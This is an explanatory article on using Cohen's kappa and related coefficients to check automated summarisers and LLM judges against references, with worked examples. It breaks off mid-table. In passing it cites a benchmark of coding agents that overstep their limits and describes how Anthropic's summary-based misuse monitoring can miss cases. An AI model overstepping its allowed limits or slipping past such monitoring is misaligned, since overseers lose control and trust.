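# Cohen's kappa as a measure of agreement between an automated summariser and a reference judge

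## What is compared when a summariser is checked against a judge

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree when they sort the same items using the same set of categories. It compares the rate at which the raters agree with the rate that chance would produce. The American psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960. Researchers first used it for pairs of people, such as two doctors diagnosing the same patients, and now also use it when one or both raters are machines.

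One rater is the summariser, an automated system that condenses long records. It may copy out sentences, write a summary in its own words, or just return a verdict. The other rater is the reference judge, a person or model whose verdicts on the same records serve as the comparison. Kappa compares labels, not texts, so someone must decide what the labels are and what they apply to before calculating it. Much of what the resulting number means depends on that decision.

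### Why a judge reads the whole source

People rely on summaries mostly because they have no time to read the originals. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined one test run in which an AI agent, a model that uses tools and works through a task in many steps, tried to produce a machine-learning research paper. The run came to almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 89% of them from sub-agents to which the main agent had handed work. Nobody reads many records that long from end to end. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several other bodies, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) accept that reading every transcript in a large collection is impractical. They recommend labelling the transcripts with automated tools and then checking a sample of the labels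 against human ones.

Whoever checks a summary needs the source, because the summary doesn't show what it leaves out. Someone reading only the summary might suspect that a refund was invented, but couldn't tell that the summary omits a refund the company promised.

*Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to summarise and cluster conversations to show how people use its Claude models. Raters read 200 conversations alongside their summaries and found 96% of the summaries accurate. The main failure was in long conversations on several topics, where the summary sometimes left out some of the user's requests and typically kept the more harmful ones. This is useful for a safety team, but it could mislead anyone who wants to know what people ordinarily ask for.

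A later Anthropic system relies more on its summaries. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company watches for misuse of a feature, released in October 2024, that lets Claude operate a computer. A single request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the page or from someone running a click farm to defraud advertisers, so a reviewer has to see many requests together. But one interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A model therefore condenses each interaction to a few hundred tokens, then condenses hundreds of those summaries, usually all from one user, into a report with a harm rating and citations to particular interactions. People use the rating to choose which reports to review.

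Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the original records and rated their accuracy and completeness on a four-point scale: yes, mostly, partially, no. They rated 96% accurate enough for a decision about harm, meaning "mostly" or better, and 98% complete enough. These are good grades, but each summary received only one verdict, from a rater who had both texts, so there was no second verdict to compare it with.

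Microsoft researchers Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing two verdicts in *From Images to Tasks*, a study of 42,617 conversations in which people uploaded images to Copilot. To protect privacy, they worked from two summaries of each conversation, each at most 50 words long. A model used these summaries to label each conversation with one or two of ten capabilities, such as recognising objects or extracting text. To find out what information the summaries had lost, the researchers had annotators label 200 conversations, once from the conversation itself and once from its summaries.

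The two sets of labels shared at least one capability in 91% of cases. Their average F1, a stricter score that is 1 when two sets of labels are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common, was 0.73. For example, a conversation labelled "recognition" and "reasoning" in one reading and only "recognition" in the other scores 0.67. Much of the shortfall may be ordinary disagreement about the labels, since in a separate sample of 200, two people who read the same summaries reached an F1 of only 0.78 with each other. Even in the fuller reading, the annotators could not see the images and had to infer from the conversation what was in them.

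### Checking the summariser and checking the judge

Many papers on summaries report agreement figures for a model that grades the summaries, rather than for the summariser. Researchers call this use of a large language model (LLM) "LLM-as-a-judge". *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 medical studies that use it. The model scores another system's output for qualities such as accuracy or completeness, and the researchers then validate the model, often by comparing its scores with an expert's. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement when the scores are categories.

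Kappa between a model's and an expert's grades of the same summaries describes the model as a grader. If a company promised refunds in 100 conversations and all 100 summaries left the promise out, a competent model and a competent expert would both fail every summary. They would agree completely even though the summariser was useless.

*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) evaluates both a summariser and the judge that grades it. A model wrote notes on customer-support cases, and evaluators answered yes or no to whether the notes covered the customer's issue, captured what the support agent had committed to, and were true to the conversation. For 522 cases, an expert auditor supplied the correct answers, and the researchers scored a model judge and a group of human annotators against them. The model judge did better than the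 annotators on almost every measure, which is a reason to trust its grades but does not show how good the notes were.

A check of the summariser itself compares two answers to the same question about a conversation, such as whether the agent committed to anything. One rater answers from the summary, and the reference judge answers from the transcript. Kappas in papers about summaries may compare other pairs of raters, so it helps to check first which pair was used.

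### Three ways to make a summary countable

An item is one thing that the summariser and the judge both label. What counts as an item depends on how the analyst divides the summary. A category is one of the labels an item can receive. Categories must be mutually exclusive, so that each item gets exactly one label from the summariser and one from the judge.

Some summarisers produce extracts, which are summaries made entirely of sentences copied from the source. Each source sentence is then an item labelled "in" or "out". If a transcript has 40 sentences, and the summariser picks five and the judge picks eight, the analyst has 40 pairs of labels to compare. No one has to decide whether two differently worded passages mean the same thing. The drawback is that two sentences can give the same information. If the summariser picks the sentence in which the agent promises the refund and the judge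 picks the one in which the agent confirms it, the labels differ on both sentences, even though a reader would see no disagreement.

**Claims made or omitted.** A summary in free prose has no copied sentences to check off, so researchers break it into small factual claims. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for 28 models and 1,800 conversations in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*. They measured completeness as the share of the conversation's key facts that appeared in the summary, and faithfulness as the share of the summary's facts that the conversation supported. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 81.7% for completeness and 96.4% for faithfulness. Its completeness ranged from 70% on media interviews to 91% on medical consultations.

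The list of key facts is itself a matter of judgment. A model drafted it and then reviewed its own draft, and human experts ruled on the facts that the model had second thoughts about. The experts' kappa with one another on those rulings was 0.60. (This is a kappa between people, about which facts matter, and it covers only the doubtful ones.)

Counting only the claims that a summary makes takes less work but misses omissions. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) reports results from a competition in which a model judge checked every claim in a medical note against the transcript. In the best entry, the judge found that 0.08% of claims were invented and 0.16% contradicted the transcript. A note of one true sentence would have scored 0% on both measures, so the organisers had the judge score coverage separately.

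Calculating kappa also requires a count of the facts that both the summariser and the judge left out. Claim counts don't include this number, because nobody can list every fact that was too trivial for either to mention.

An analyst can compare two answers to a question set in advance, such as "was a refund promised?", one based on the summary and the other on the transcript. Each transcript is then one item, the categories are yes and no, and all four combinations of answers can be counted. Whoever answers from the summary, whether a person, a second model or the summariser itself, will make some mistakes, and kappa cannot separate these from faults in the summary. The method also ignores everything outside the question, so a summary that gets the refund right but the customer's complaint wrong still counts as a match.

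The analyst chooses how fine the categories are. Dubois and colleagues used four for a tool that detects when an AI agent refuses a task: no refusal, partial, indirect and critical. If these were merged into refusal and no refusal, confusing a partial refusal with an indirect one would no longer count as a disagreement, so the same tool can look better on two categories than on four. Ye and colleagues note that kappa does not directly apply when an item can have several labels at once, as the Copilot conversations could. One workaround is to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

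### Two hundred transcripts

In an invented example, a company has 200 customer-service transcripts, and the question for each is whether the agent promised a refund. The summariser's answer comes from its summary, and the reference judge's comes from the full transcript.

| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Summariser: yes** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **Summariser: no** | 20 | 140 | 160 |
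| **Total** | 50 | 150 | 200 |

A label rate is the share of items to which one side gives a certain label. The summariser's label rate for "yes" is 40 out of 200, or 20%, and the judge's is 50 out of 200, or 25%. Prevalence is the share of items that belong to a category according to the judge, so the prevalence of refund promises is also 25%. If the judge makes mistakes, the true prevalence may differ.

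Two further figures are calculated by treating the judge's answers as correct. Sensitivity is the share of the judge's yes answers that the summariser also marks yes, here 30 of the 50 promised refunds, or 60%. Specificity is the share of the judge's no answers that the summariser also marks no, here 140 of 150, or about 93%. This summariser rarely reports a refund that wasn't promised, but it misses two in every five that were. Computer scientists usually call sensitivity "recall" and pair it with precision, the share of the summariser's yes answers that are right, here 30 of 40, or 75%.

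We can fill in the whole table only because the judge read all 200 transcripts. If the judge had read only the 40 that the summariser flagged, the top row and the precision of 75% would be the same, but we could not calculate the sensitivity because the 20 missed refunds would not be counted. Dubois and colleagues therefore tell analysts to sample items that the tool did not flag as well as those it did.

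Anthropic's monitoring is an example of this problem. Sumers and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the harm ratings on their user reports against human judgment, but did not publish the results. Their reviewers read the report first and checked the original records only if the report indicated a violation, so both the tool and the reviewers would have missed a harmful user whose report looked innocent.

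If only a few transcripts contain the behaviour of interest, a random sample may include none of them, so the guide recommends deliberately selecting more of them. The behaviour's prevalence in the sample then depends partly on the analyst's choices and no longer describes the full collection. The guide also advises hiding the automated labels from human raters, since raters who know the summariser's answer may drift towards it.

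Observed agreement (p_o), the most obvious figure to take from the table, is the share of items to which the two sides give the same label. They agree on 30 yeses and 140 noes, so p_o is 170 out of 200, or 85%.

The summariser's 85% agreement with the judge is only ten percentage points higher than that of a summariser that always answers "no". Such a summariser would match the judge on all 150 transcripts without a refund, which is 75% of the total. Its sensitivity would be zero, whereas the real summariser finds 30 of the 50 refunds.

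The agreement a summariser can reach by always giving the same answer depends on prevalence. If the company had promised refunds in only 10 of the 200 conversations, always answering "no" would match the judge on 95%, while a summariser that caught half of these promises but raised ten false alarms would match on only 92.5%. The effect is extreme with the medical notes, where the judge found fault with at most 0.24% of the best entry's claims. A checker that marked every claim as supported, without reading any transcripts, would have agreed with the judge more than 99.7% of the time.

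## How kappa is calculated and what it assumes

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Estimating this agreement requires a chance model, an assumption about how the raters would label if their labels were unrelated to the items. In Cohen's model, each rater keeps its own label rates but assigns the labels to items at random.

In the refund example, the summariser answers yes on 20% of the transcripts and the judge on 25%. If each answered at random at these rates, both would answer yes on 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of transcripts and both no on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. Expected agreement (p_e) is the sum of these, 0.65. With more than two categories, the analyst multiplies the summariser's rate by the judge's rate for each category and adds the products.

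Cohen's 1960 definition combines observed and expected agreement:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For the refund table, kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.20 / 0.35 = 0.57. Chance would produce 130 matches in 200 transcripts, so at most 70 more were possible. The summariser achieved 40 more.

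One can picture p_e by imagining that someone takes the summariser's 40 yeses and 160 noes and deals them out to the transcripts blindly. On average, 10 of the yeses would land on transcripts with a refund promise and 120 of the noes on transcripts without one. A summariser that always answers "no" does better than this, matching the judge on 75%, but its kappa is 0. Its own expected agreement is 0 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 0.75, which is exactly what it achieves. (Other statisticians have defined p_e differently, and their versions can give other results on the same table.)

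A kappa of 1 means the summariser and the judge agree on every item, and a kappa of 0 means they agree as often as their label rates alone would predict. A negative kappa means they agree less often than that. A value just under 0 is usually noise, while a strongly negative one suggests that somebody swapped the labels. If the summariser gave the opposite of the judge's answer on all 200 transcripts, p_o would be 0, p_e would be 0.375 and kappa would be −0.6.

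Kappa can't go below −1, because p_e is at most one half when two raters never agree. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes from the University of York, incorrectly states that kappa can take any negative value.

Kappa also cannot reach 1 when the summariser and the judge use the labels at different rates. The summariser has 40 yeses and the judge 50, so even if the judge agreed with all 40, they would differ on ten transcripts and kappa would be 0.86.

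### Conditions for using the formula

Both sides must use the same fixed list of mutually exclusive categories. If an analyst adds a category such as "refund hinted at" halfway through, the earlier labels will have been chosen from a different list than the later ones.

The summariser and the judge must also work independently, meaning that neither sees the other's answers. Otherwise kappa can rise even if the summary is no better. Statistical independence is a separate assumption, used only to calculate expected agreement. *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* (Vanbelle, 2017) defines expected agreement as the agreement two raters would reach if their labels were statistically independent, so that knowing one rater's label would not help predict the other's. The actual labels are not expected to be independent in this sense, because the summariser and the judge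 work from the same conversation.

The items should also be independent of one another. Two hundred conversations with 200 different customers probably are, but 200 claims from 20 conversations are not, because a summariser that misinterprets a conversation will tend to get several claims about it wrong. This dependence changes the margin of error but not how the analyst calculates kappa.

Plain kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. In *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (1969), Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt recommend weighted kappa, introduced by Cohen in 1968, when the analyst can specify how serious each disagreement is. On the four-point scale that Anthropic's staff used for accuracy (yes, mostly, partially, no), confusing "yes" with "mostly" might count as one step and confusing "yes" with "no" as three.

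The choice of weights can greatly change kappa for the same ratings. In an example from the York notes, a family doctor and a health visitor each rated the physical health of 366 patients as poor, fair, good or excellent. Plain kappa was 0.13. It rose to 0.23 with penalties proportional to the number of steps between the two ratings, and to 0.35 with penalties proportional to the square of that number. Merging the four grades into two and using plain kappa gave 0.31. An analyst should therefore choose the weights before seeing the results and report them with kappa.

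### Kappa and the phi coefficient

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no answers. On a two-by-two table, the analyst multiplies the two agreement counts together, subtracts the product of the two disagreement counts, and divides by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

phi = (30 × 140 − 10 × 20) / √(40 × 160 × 50 × 150) = 4,000 / 6,928 = 0.577

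Kappa for the same table is 0.571. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, explain why kappa and phi are so close. Let A be the judge's yeses times the summariser's noes (50 × 160 = 8,000) and B the summariser's yeses times the judge's noes (40 × 150 = 6,000). Phi divides the 4,000 by √(A × B), while kappa divides it by the average of A and B, which is 7,000. The average of two positive numbers is never smaller than the square root of their product, so kappa is never further from 0 than phi. They are equal only when A equals B, which happens when the judge and the summariser answer yes equally often.

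The difference is easier to see with a second invented summariser, which flags 100 of the 200 transcripts. It catches all 50 refund promises but also flags 50 transcripts that don't contain one.

| | Original summariser | Summariser that flags 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Promises found, out of 50 | 30 | 50 |
| False alarms | 10 | 50 |
| Label rate for "yes" (judge: 25%) | 20% | 50% |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.75 |
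| Expected agreement | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.571 | 0.500 |
| Phi | 0.577 | 0.577 |

Phi is the same for both summarisers, but kappa is lower for the one that answers yes twice as often as the judge. Whether that summariser should score lower depends on its purpose. A team that must not miss a promise, and has time to check 100 transcripts, would prefer it.

Rao and Callison-Burch therefore treat the gap between kappa and phi as a measure of how much the two label rates differ. The measure is rough, because the same difference in rates produces a much wider gap when the category is rare. Kappa is 99% of phi when the label rates are 20% and 25%, but 69% of phi when they are 1% and 6%. Anyone who has the table can read the two label rates directly from it.

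Neither kappa nor phi shows the direction of the errors. Both would stay the same if the summariser had invented 20 refunds and missed 10, instead of inventing 10 and missing 20. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore ask researchers to publish the whole table, or at least precision and recall.

They also warn against reporting several coefficients as if each were independent evidence. On yes-or-no labels, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is popular in machine learning, all equal phi, so reporting more than one of them adds no information.

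### When one side cannot tell

Raters don't always answer yes or no. A model judge may be allowed to reply that it cannot assess a question, and a person may find nothing in a summary that answers the question. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on model judges and found that researchers handled such answers differently, usually without presenting their method as a choice. Some left the items out, some counted the answers as "no", and some kept "cannot tell" as a third category.

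They work through an invented table of 100 items, in which at least one rater answered "cannot tell" on 30. The York notes have a similar table with real data. It shows whether 94 schoolchildren said they had recently had a cough, first on a questionnaire and then in an interview, and some answered "don't know". The notes give kappa with "don't know" kept as a category and with it merged into "no". Kappa with those answers left out can be calculated from the same counts.

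| Treatment of "cannot tell" | Rao and Callison-Burch's table | Cough survey |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Counted as "no" | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Kept as a third category | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Rao and Callison-Burch argue that the three treatments of "cannot tell" answers estimate different quantities, so none is the correct version of the others. Leaving those items out measures agreement only where both sides answered yes or no. The result describes the full collection only if abstentions are unrelated to how hard the items are, which is unlikely, since raters presumably abstain most on the hard ones. Counting "cannot tell" as "no" keeps every item but no longer distinguishes doubt from denial. Treating it as a third category counts a disagreement whenever one side answers "cannot tell" and the other answers yes or no.

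For a summariser, the choice matters more than these small differences suggest, because an omission leaves the reader of the summary with no information on that point. Suppose that, of the 160 summaries counted as "no" in the refund table, 80 state that there was no refund promise and 80 don't mention refunds. Suppose also that all 20 missed promises are among the 80 that don't mention refunds.

If silence counts as "no", kappa is 0.57 as before. If silence counts as "cannot tell" and the analyst excludes those items, 120 transcripts remain. The summariser and the judge agree on 30 yeses and 80 noes, the ten false alarms are the only disagreements, and kappa is 0.80. The summariser looks better because the analyst has removed every promise that the summariser left out.

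Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the coverage, the share of items that remain, next to any kappa calculated this way. Coverage here is 60%. They note that a kappa of 0.7 with 40% of the items missing isn't comparable with a kappa of 0.7 with 5% missing.

### One kappa for several questions

Rao and Callison-Burch distinguish three ways to get a single figure when an analyst asks several questions about each transcript. The analyst can pool all the answers into one table, average the kappas for the individual questions, or reduce each transcript to one overall verdict, such as "everything correct", and compare those verdicts.

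In their example, one criterion applies to 80% of items and has a kappa of 0.9, while another applies to 5% and has a kappa of 0.2, so the average kappa is 0.55. They put the pooled kappa near 0.85, but it is 0.89 if both raters have the same label rates. The kappa for overall verdicts could take almost any value, depending on how the analyst combines the answers. Vanbelle also warns that agreement at one level, such as single images, doesn't predict agreement at another, such as whole patients.

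Pooling also means that a summariser could get a high kappa without reading the conversations, just by knowing the usual answer to each question. Suppose the questions are whether the customer described a problem (true of 80% of conversations) and whether the agent promised a refund (true of 5%). A summariser that always answers yes to the first and no to the second has a kappa of 0 on each. But over 100 conversations it matches the judge on 80 + 95 = 175 of the 200 answers. It answers yes half the time overall, so p_e for the pooled table is 0.50, and the pooled kappa is (0.875 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.75.

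An average avoids this but can hide a great deal. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports how well Google's Gemini-3-Flash model agreed with human annotators on four kinds of violation. The kappas were 0.85, 0.37, −0.01 and −0.02. Their average, 0.30, is a fair description of at most one of them. (The two negative values come from violations that were very rare.)

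*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tests whether AI agents get the details of academic references right. A model judge and a person each graded the same 521 fields, such as authors and year, and their pooled kappa was a disappointing 0.67. Excluding the publication type field raised kappa to 0.77, and excluding the digital identifier field as well raised it to 0.84. The judge and the person had disagreed systematically on both fields. For instance, the person treated a preprint and the published article as versions of one work, and the judge did not. A clearer instruction might remove this kind of disagreement, which can't be seen from the pooled kappa alone.

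### The margin of error

A different 200 transcripts would have given a somewhat different kappa. Cohen's 1960 paper included a formula for the standard error, which measures how much kappa would typically vary from one sample of N items to another:

standard error = √( p_o(1 − p_o) / (N(1 − p_e)²) )

For the refund table, this formula gives a standard error of 0.072. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt showed in 1969 that the formula is wrong because it treats each side's label totals as fixed while letting the counts inside the table vary freely, and these assumptions contradict each other. In the many examples they tried, the formula's result was too large. Their replacement gives a standard error of 0.069 for the refund table and a 95% confidence interval for kappa from 0.44 to 0.71.

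The correction rarely changes a conclusion. In the 1969 paper's example of 200 cases, it lowers the standard error from 0.062 to 0.054. The York notes still give the older formula. More importantly, even with 200 transcripts, kappa is uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction.

Both formulas assume independent items. If the 200 items were ten claims from each of 20 transcripts, and all the claims in a transcript always received the same ratings, there would effectively be only 20 independent items. The standard error would be about three times as large, and the interval would run from about 0.14 to 1. Real claims are less closely linked than that, but nobody knows beforehand how much less.

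The usual remedy is a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data. The analyst picks transcripts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The new sample includes every claim from each transcript picked. The analyst calculates kappa for the new sample, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

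*Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists*, a study of dental X-rays, did this with 5,000 resamples, keeping the nine findings for each patient together. Resampling the findings individually would have treated nine judgments about one patient as if they concerned nine patients. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend the same grouping for model judges that apply several criteria to one text.

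A summariser may write a different summary each time it runs on the same transcript. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (2026) used models to grade chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis, and averaged each kappa over 25 runs to account for this kind of variation. The average kappa between a judge model and the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, depending on the model.

Averaging over runs gives a steadier estimate of how a model typically performs. But a company that summarises each transcript once gets a single run, so it also needs to know how widely the runs differ. Treating five runs on 200 transcripts as 1,000 items would make the confidence interval far too narrow, so all five runs on a transcript should stay together in the bootstrap. If the analyst takes the majority answer of the five runs, kappa describes that majority vote, which may be more reliable than any single summary.

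Setting a model's temperature to 0, its most repeatable setting, reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges on three public benchmarks and collected about 541,000 verdicts, all at temperature 0. Seventeen of the models repeated the judging three to five times on two of the benchmarks. Their agreement with themselves, on a scale much like kappa's, averaged 0.94 on one and 0.91 on the other.

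Norman and colleagues publish their kappas without intervals because they scored every item in each benchmark. If one cares only about those items, this removes the uncertainty from sampling, but the kappas can still vary between runs. On one benchmark, MT-Bench, neighbouring models in the ranking differ by only 0.006 in kappa on average, so a second run could well put them in a different order.

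Consistency doesn't prove quality, either. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most consistent of the 17 models, with a consistency of 0.99 on MT-Bench. But when Norman and colleagues showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time.

### Checking a published kappa

Papers often publish observed agreement and kappa without expected agreement. Rearranging Cohen's formula recovers it:

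p_e = (p_o − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

If the result is impossible for the labels in question, the two published figures probably don't come from the same table.

The study of academic references passes this test. Its observed agreement of 0.804 and kappa of 0.67 imply a p_e of 0.41. The study prints the full table for its three grades, and multiplying the label rates from that table gives a p_e of 0.405.

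Rounding makes this method imprecise when kappa is high. An agreement of 0.96 with a kappa of 0.90 implies a p_e of 0.60, but if both figures are rounded to two decimals, the true value could be between 0.53 and 0.67. The two figures must also describe the same comparison. In the review of medical studies by Li and colleagues, the median agreement between model judges and experts is 0.83 across 13 studies, but the median kappa of 0.78 covers only ten, so the two medians can't be used to calculate p_e. Combining them would give 0.23, which would be very low for yes-or-no questions.

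#### The case of MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues' main finding is what they call "kappa deflation", the amount by which a judge's raw agreement exceeds its kappa. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, in which a judge compares two chatbots' answers to the same question and picks the better one or calls a tie. Human experts had also judged these comparisons.

All 21 models matched the human verdicts about 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. On average, kappa was 38.6 percentage points lower than raw agreement. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well models judge, and that a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48.

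Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of any judge, at 0.511, with an agreement of 0.849. These figures imply a p_e of (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.69, and the implied values for the other 20 models are between 0.66 and 0.72. But the paper describes the labels as balanced between the two answers and ties, and puts p_e at about one third. With that p_e, an agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77.

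The judge's label rates cannot explain the difference. If people use three labels equally often, p_e is one third whatever the judge's label rates are. If the analyst removes the ties and people choose each side half the time, p_e is one half, and an observed agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of 0.70.

The likely explanation is that the two columns cover different comparisons. Norman and colleagues state that their agreement figure, which they call exact match, leaves out every comparison that people called a tie. They don't state that kappa does the same, and judging from the published numbers, it seems to include the ties.

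This fits what other researchers have found. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of verdicts when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. It gives 33% as the agreement rate for random judges with ties included, so GPT-4's kappa would be about 0.49, close to the top of the range in the new study.

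Model judges may rarely call ties, which would explain why ties lower agreement so much. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared GPT-4.1 with human voters on similar pairs of answers and found that the model called a tie in only 4.25% of cases. A judge that never calls a tie disagrees with people whenever they do. Suppose people called a fifth of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly between the two answers, and this judge matched them on 84.9% of the comparisons they didn't call ties. Its agreement over all comparisons would be 68%, p_e would be 0.40, and kappa would be 0.47, close to the published values.

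Results on RewardBench, another of the three benchmarks, also support the inference. Its human labels contain no ties, and Norman and colleagues randomised which side the better answer appeared on, so p_e should be about one half. The published figures imply values from 0.50 to 0.60.

On the third benchmark, JudgeBench, the two measures may also treat a judge's own ties or unreadable answers differently. JudgeBench has no human ties either, but the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro imply a p_e of 0.77 and those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply 0.65. Two judges that each match the same yes-or-no labels more than 95% of the time can't have label rates different enough to produce that gap.

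If the inference is right, roughly half of the 38.6-point gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench comes from calculating them on different sets of items, and the rest comes from the correction for chance. In the example of the judge that never calls a tie, counting the ties lowers agreement by 17 points, from 84.9% to 68%, and the correction subtracts another 21. For GPT-4 in the 2023 paper, the two steps are 19 and 17 points. When both figures come from the same table, the gap is p_e(1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e), so it depends on the judge as well as the benchmark, contrary to what Norman and colleagues suggest. A judge that makes fewer errors has a smaller gap. Their advice to publish kappa next to raw agreement is still sound, provided that both figures count the same items.

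## Rival definitions of agreement by chance

Cohen's expected agreement of 0.65 for the refund table depends on his chance model as well as on the label rates. A different model gives a different figure for the same labels. In *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, Zhao, Liu and Deng (2013) analysed 22 measures of agreement, 18 of which correct for chance. Five still in regular use are Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi, Krippendorff's alpha, Bennett's S and Gwet's AC1. All five fit Cohen's formula and use the same p_o, so they differ only in p_e.

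### Five chance models

Artstein and Poesio explain kappa, pi and S in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008) by asking how a rater would label an item without looking at it. Under Cohen's kappa, the rater would still use each label as often as it did when it could see the items.

William Scott had proposed pi in 1955, five years before kappa. He assumed that blind raters would all draw from one set of rates, those of the categories in the world, and he estimated these by pooling both raters' labels. The summariser and the judge gave 90 yeses among 400 labels, or 22.5%. Expected agreement is the sum of the squared pooled rates:

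p_e = 0.225² + 0.775² = 0.651

This makes pi 0.570. Joseph Fleiss extended pi to more than two raters in 1971 but called the result kappa, and the name is still used. Artstein and Poesio warn that "kappa" in computational linguistics usually means Fleiss's version, so a published kappa may be a form of pi.

Klaus Krippendorff's alpha also pools the labels. It works with disagreement instead of agreement, which lets it handle missing labels, any number of raters, and disagreements of different sizes, including distances between texts. For plain yes-or-no labels, it differs from pi only by a correction for small samples. Pi's blind raters put each label back in the pool after drawing it, but alpha's do not. The chance that two labels drawn alpha's way from the 400 differ is 2 × 90 × 310 / (400 × 399) = 0.350, so alpha is 1 − 0.15 / 0.350 = 0.571. *Measuring Agreement Using Guessing Models and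 Knowledge Coefficients* (Moss, 2023) shows that alpha is exactly pi plus (1 − pi) / n, where n is the total number of labels. The correction adds 0.001 here and would add 0.011 with 20 transcripts.

Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein published S in 1954. Their blind rater uses every category equally often, so p_e is 1 divided by the number of categories, regardless of the label rates. For two categories, p_e is 0.5 and S is 2p_o − 1, which is 0.70 here. Medical researchers call this two-category version PABAK, for "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa". Others call S the Brennan–Prediger coefficient or, with two categories, G or Maxwell's RE.

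Kilem Gwet's AC1 comes from a more detailed model, which *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (Westover, Westover and Westover, 2024) calls "occasional guessing". In this model, both raters label the easy items correctly. On the hard ones, each picks one of two labels at random, so they agree by luck half the time. If r is the share of hard items, the share of all items on which they agree by luck is r / 2.

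Nobody can observe r, so Gwet estimated it from how evenly the raters use the two labels. If p is the pooled rate of yeses, p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of one quarter when yes and no are equally common, as they would be if the raters tossed a coin every time. Gwet divided p(1 − p) by this maximum to estimate r. For the refund table, r is 4 × 0.225 × 0.775 = 0.70, expected agreement is half of that, and AC1 is 0.77. With k categories, p_e is the sum of p(1 − p) over the categories, divided by k − 1.

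| Measure | How a rater labels when guessing | p_e | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | At its own label rates | 0.650 | 0.57 |
| Scott's pi | At the pooled rates | 0.651 | 0.57 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | At the pooled rates, without replacement | 0.650 | 0.57 |
| Bennett's S | Every category equally often | 0.500 | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | By coin toss, on hard items only | 0.349 | 0.77 |

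### Kappa or pi

Kappa and pi differ only when the summariser and the judge use the labels at different rates. For the summariser that flagged 100 of the 200 transcripts, kappa is 0.50, while pi and alpha are both 0.47. The difference in label rates counts as disagreement in pi, whereas the expected agreement in kappa partly accounts for it.

Researchers disagree about which definition is right. *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of language models as judges, used pi because differences between raters' average behaviour are part of what it set out to measure. A model that says yes too often is a worse judge, and its agreement score should reflect that.

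Artstein and Poesio think the choice depends on the purpose. Pi estimates how far any two raters following the same instructions would agree, which matters when one person labels most of a collection and a second person checks a sample. Kappa describes the two raters who produced the labels. Their example is an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst, who agree less often than two neutral analysts would, but whose advice is more convincing when they do.

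Kappa fits a check of one summariser against one judge better than pi does, because the summariser and the judge are not interchangeable. The two coefficients usually differ only slightly, and Artstein and Poesio had to experiment at length to construct a table in which they fell on opposite sides of a conventional cut-off of 0.80.

Alpha is nearly equivalent to pi. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, incorrectly states that alpha is mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters with no missing labels. Alpha and kappa happen to match to three decimals on the refund table, but they differ for the summariser with 100 flags.

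### Why S and AC1 are higher

With two categories, AC1's expected agreement is exactly 1 minus pi's, which is the rate at which pi's blind raters would disagree. When yes and no are equally common, both values are 0.5, the same as for S. As one label becomes more common, pi's expected agreement rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0, so the two measures differ most when the labels are lopsided. On the refund table, with about three noes for every yes, the gap is already 0.20.

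The effect is clearest with the summariser that answers "no" to everything.

| | Original summariser | Summariser that flags 100 | Always "no" |
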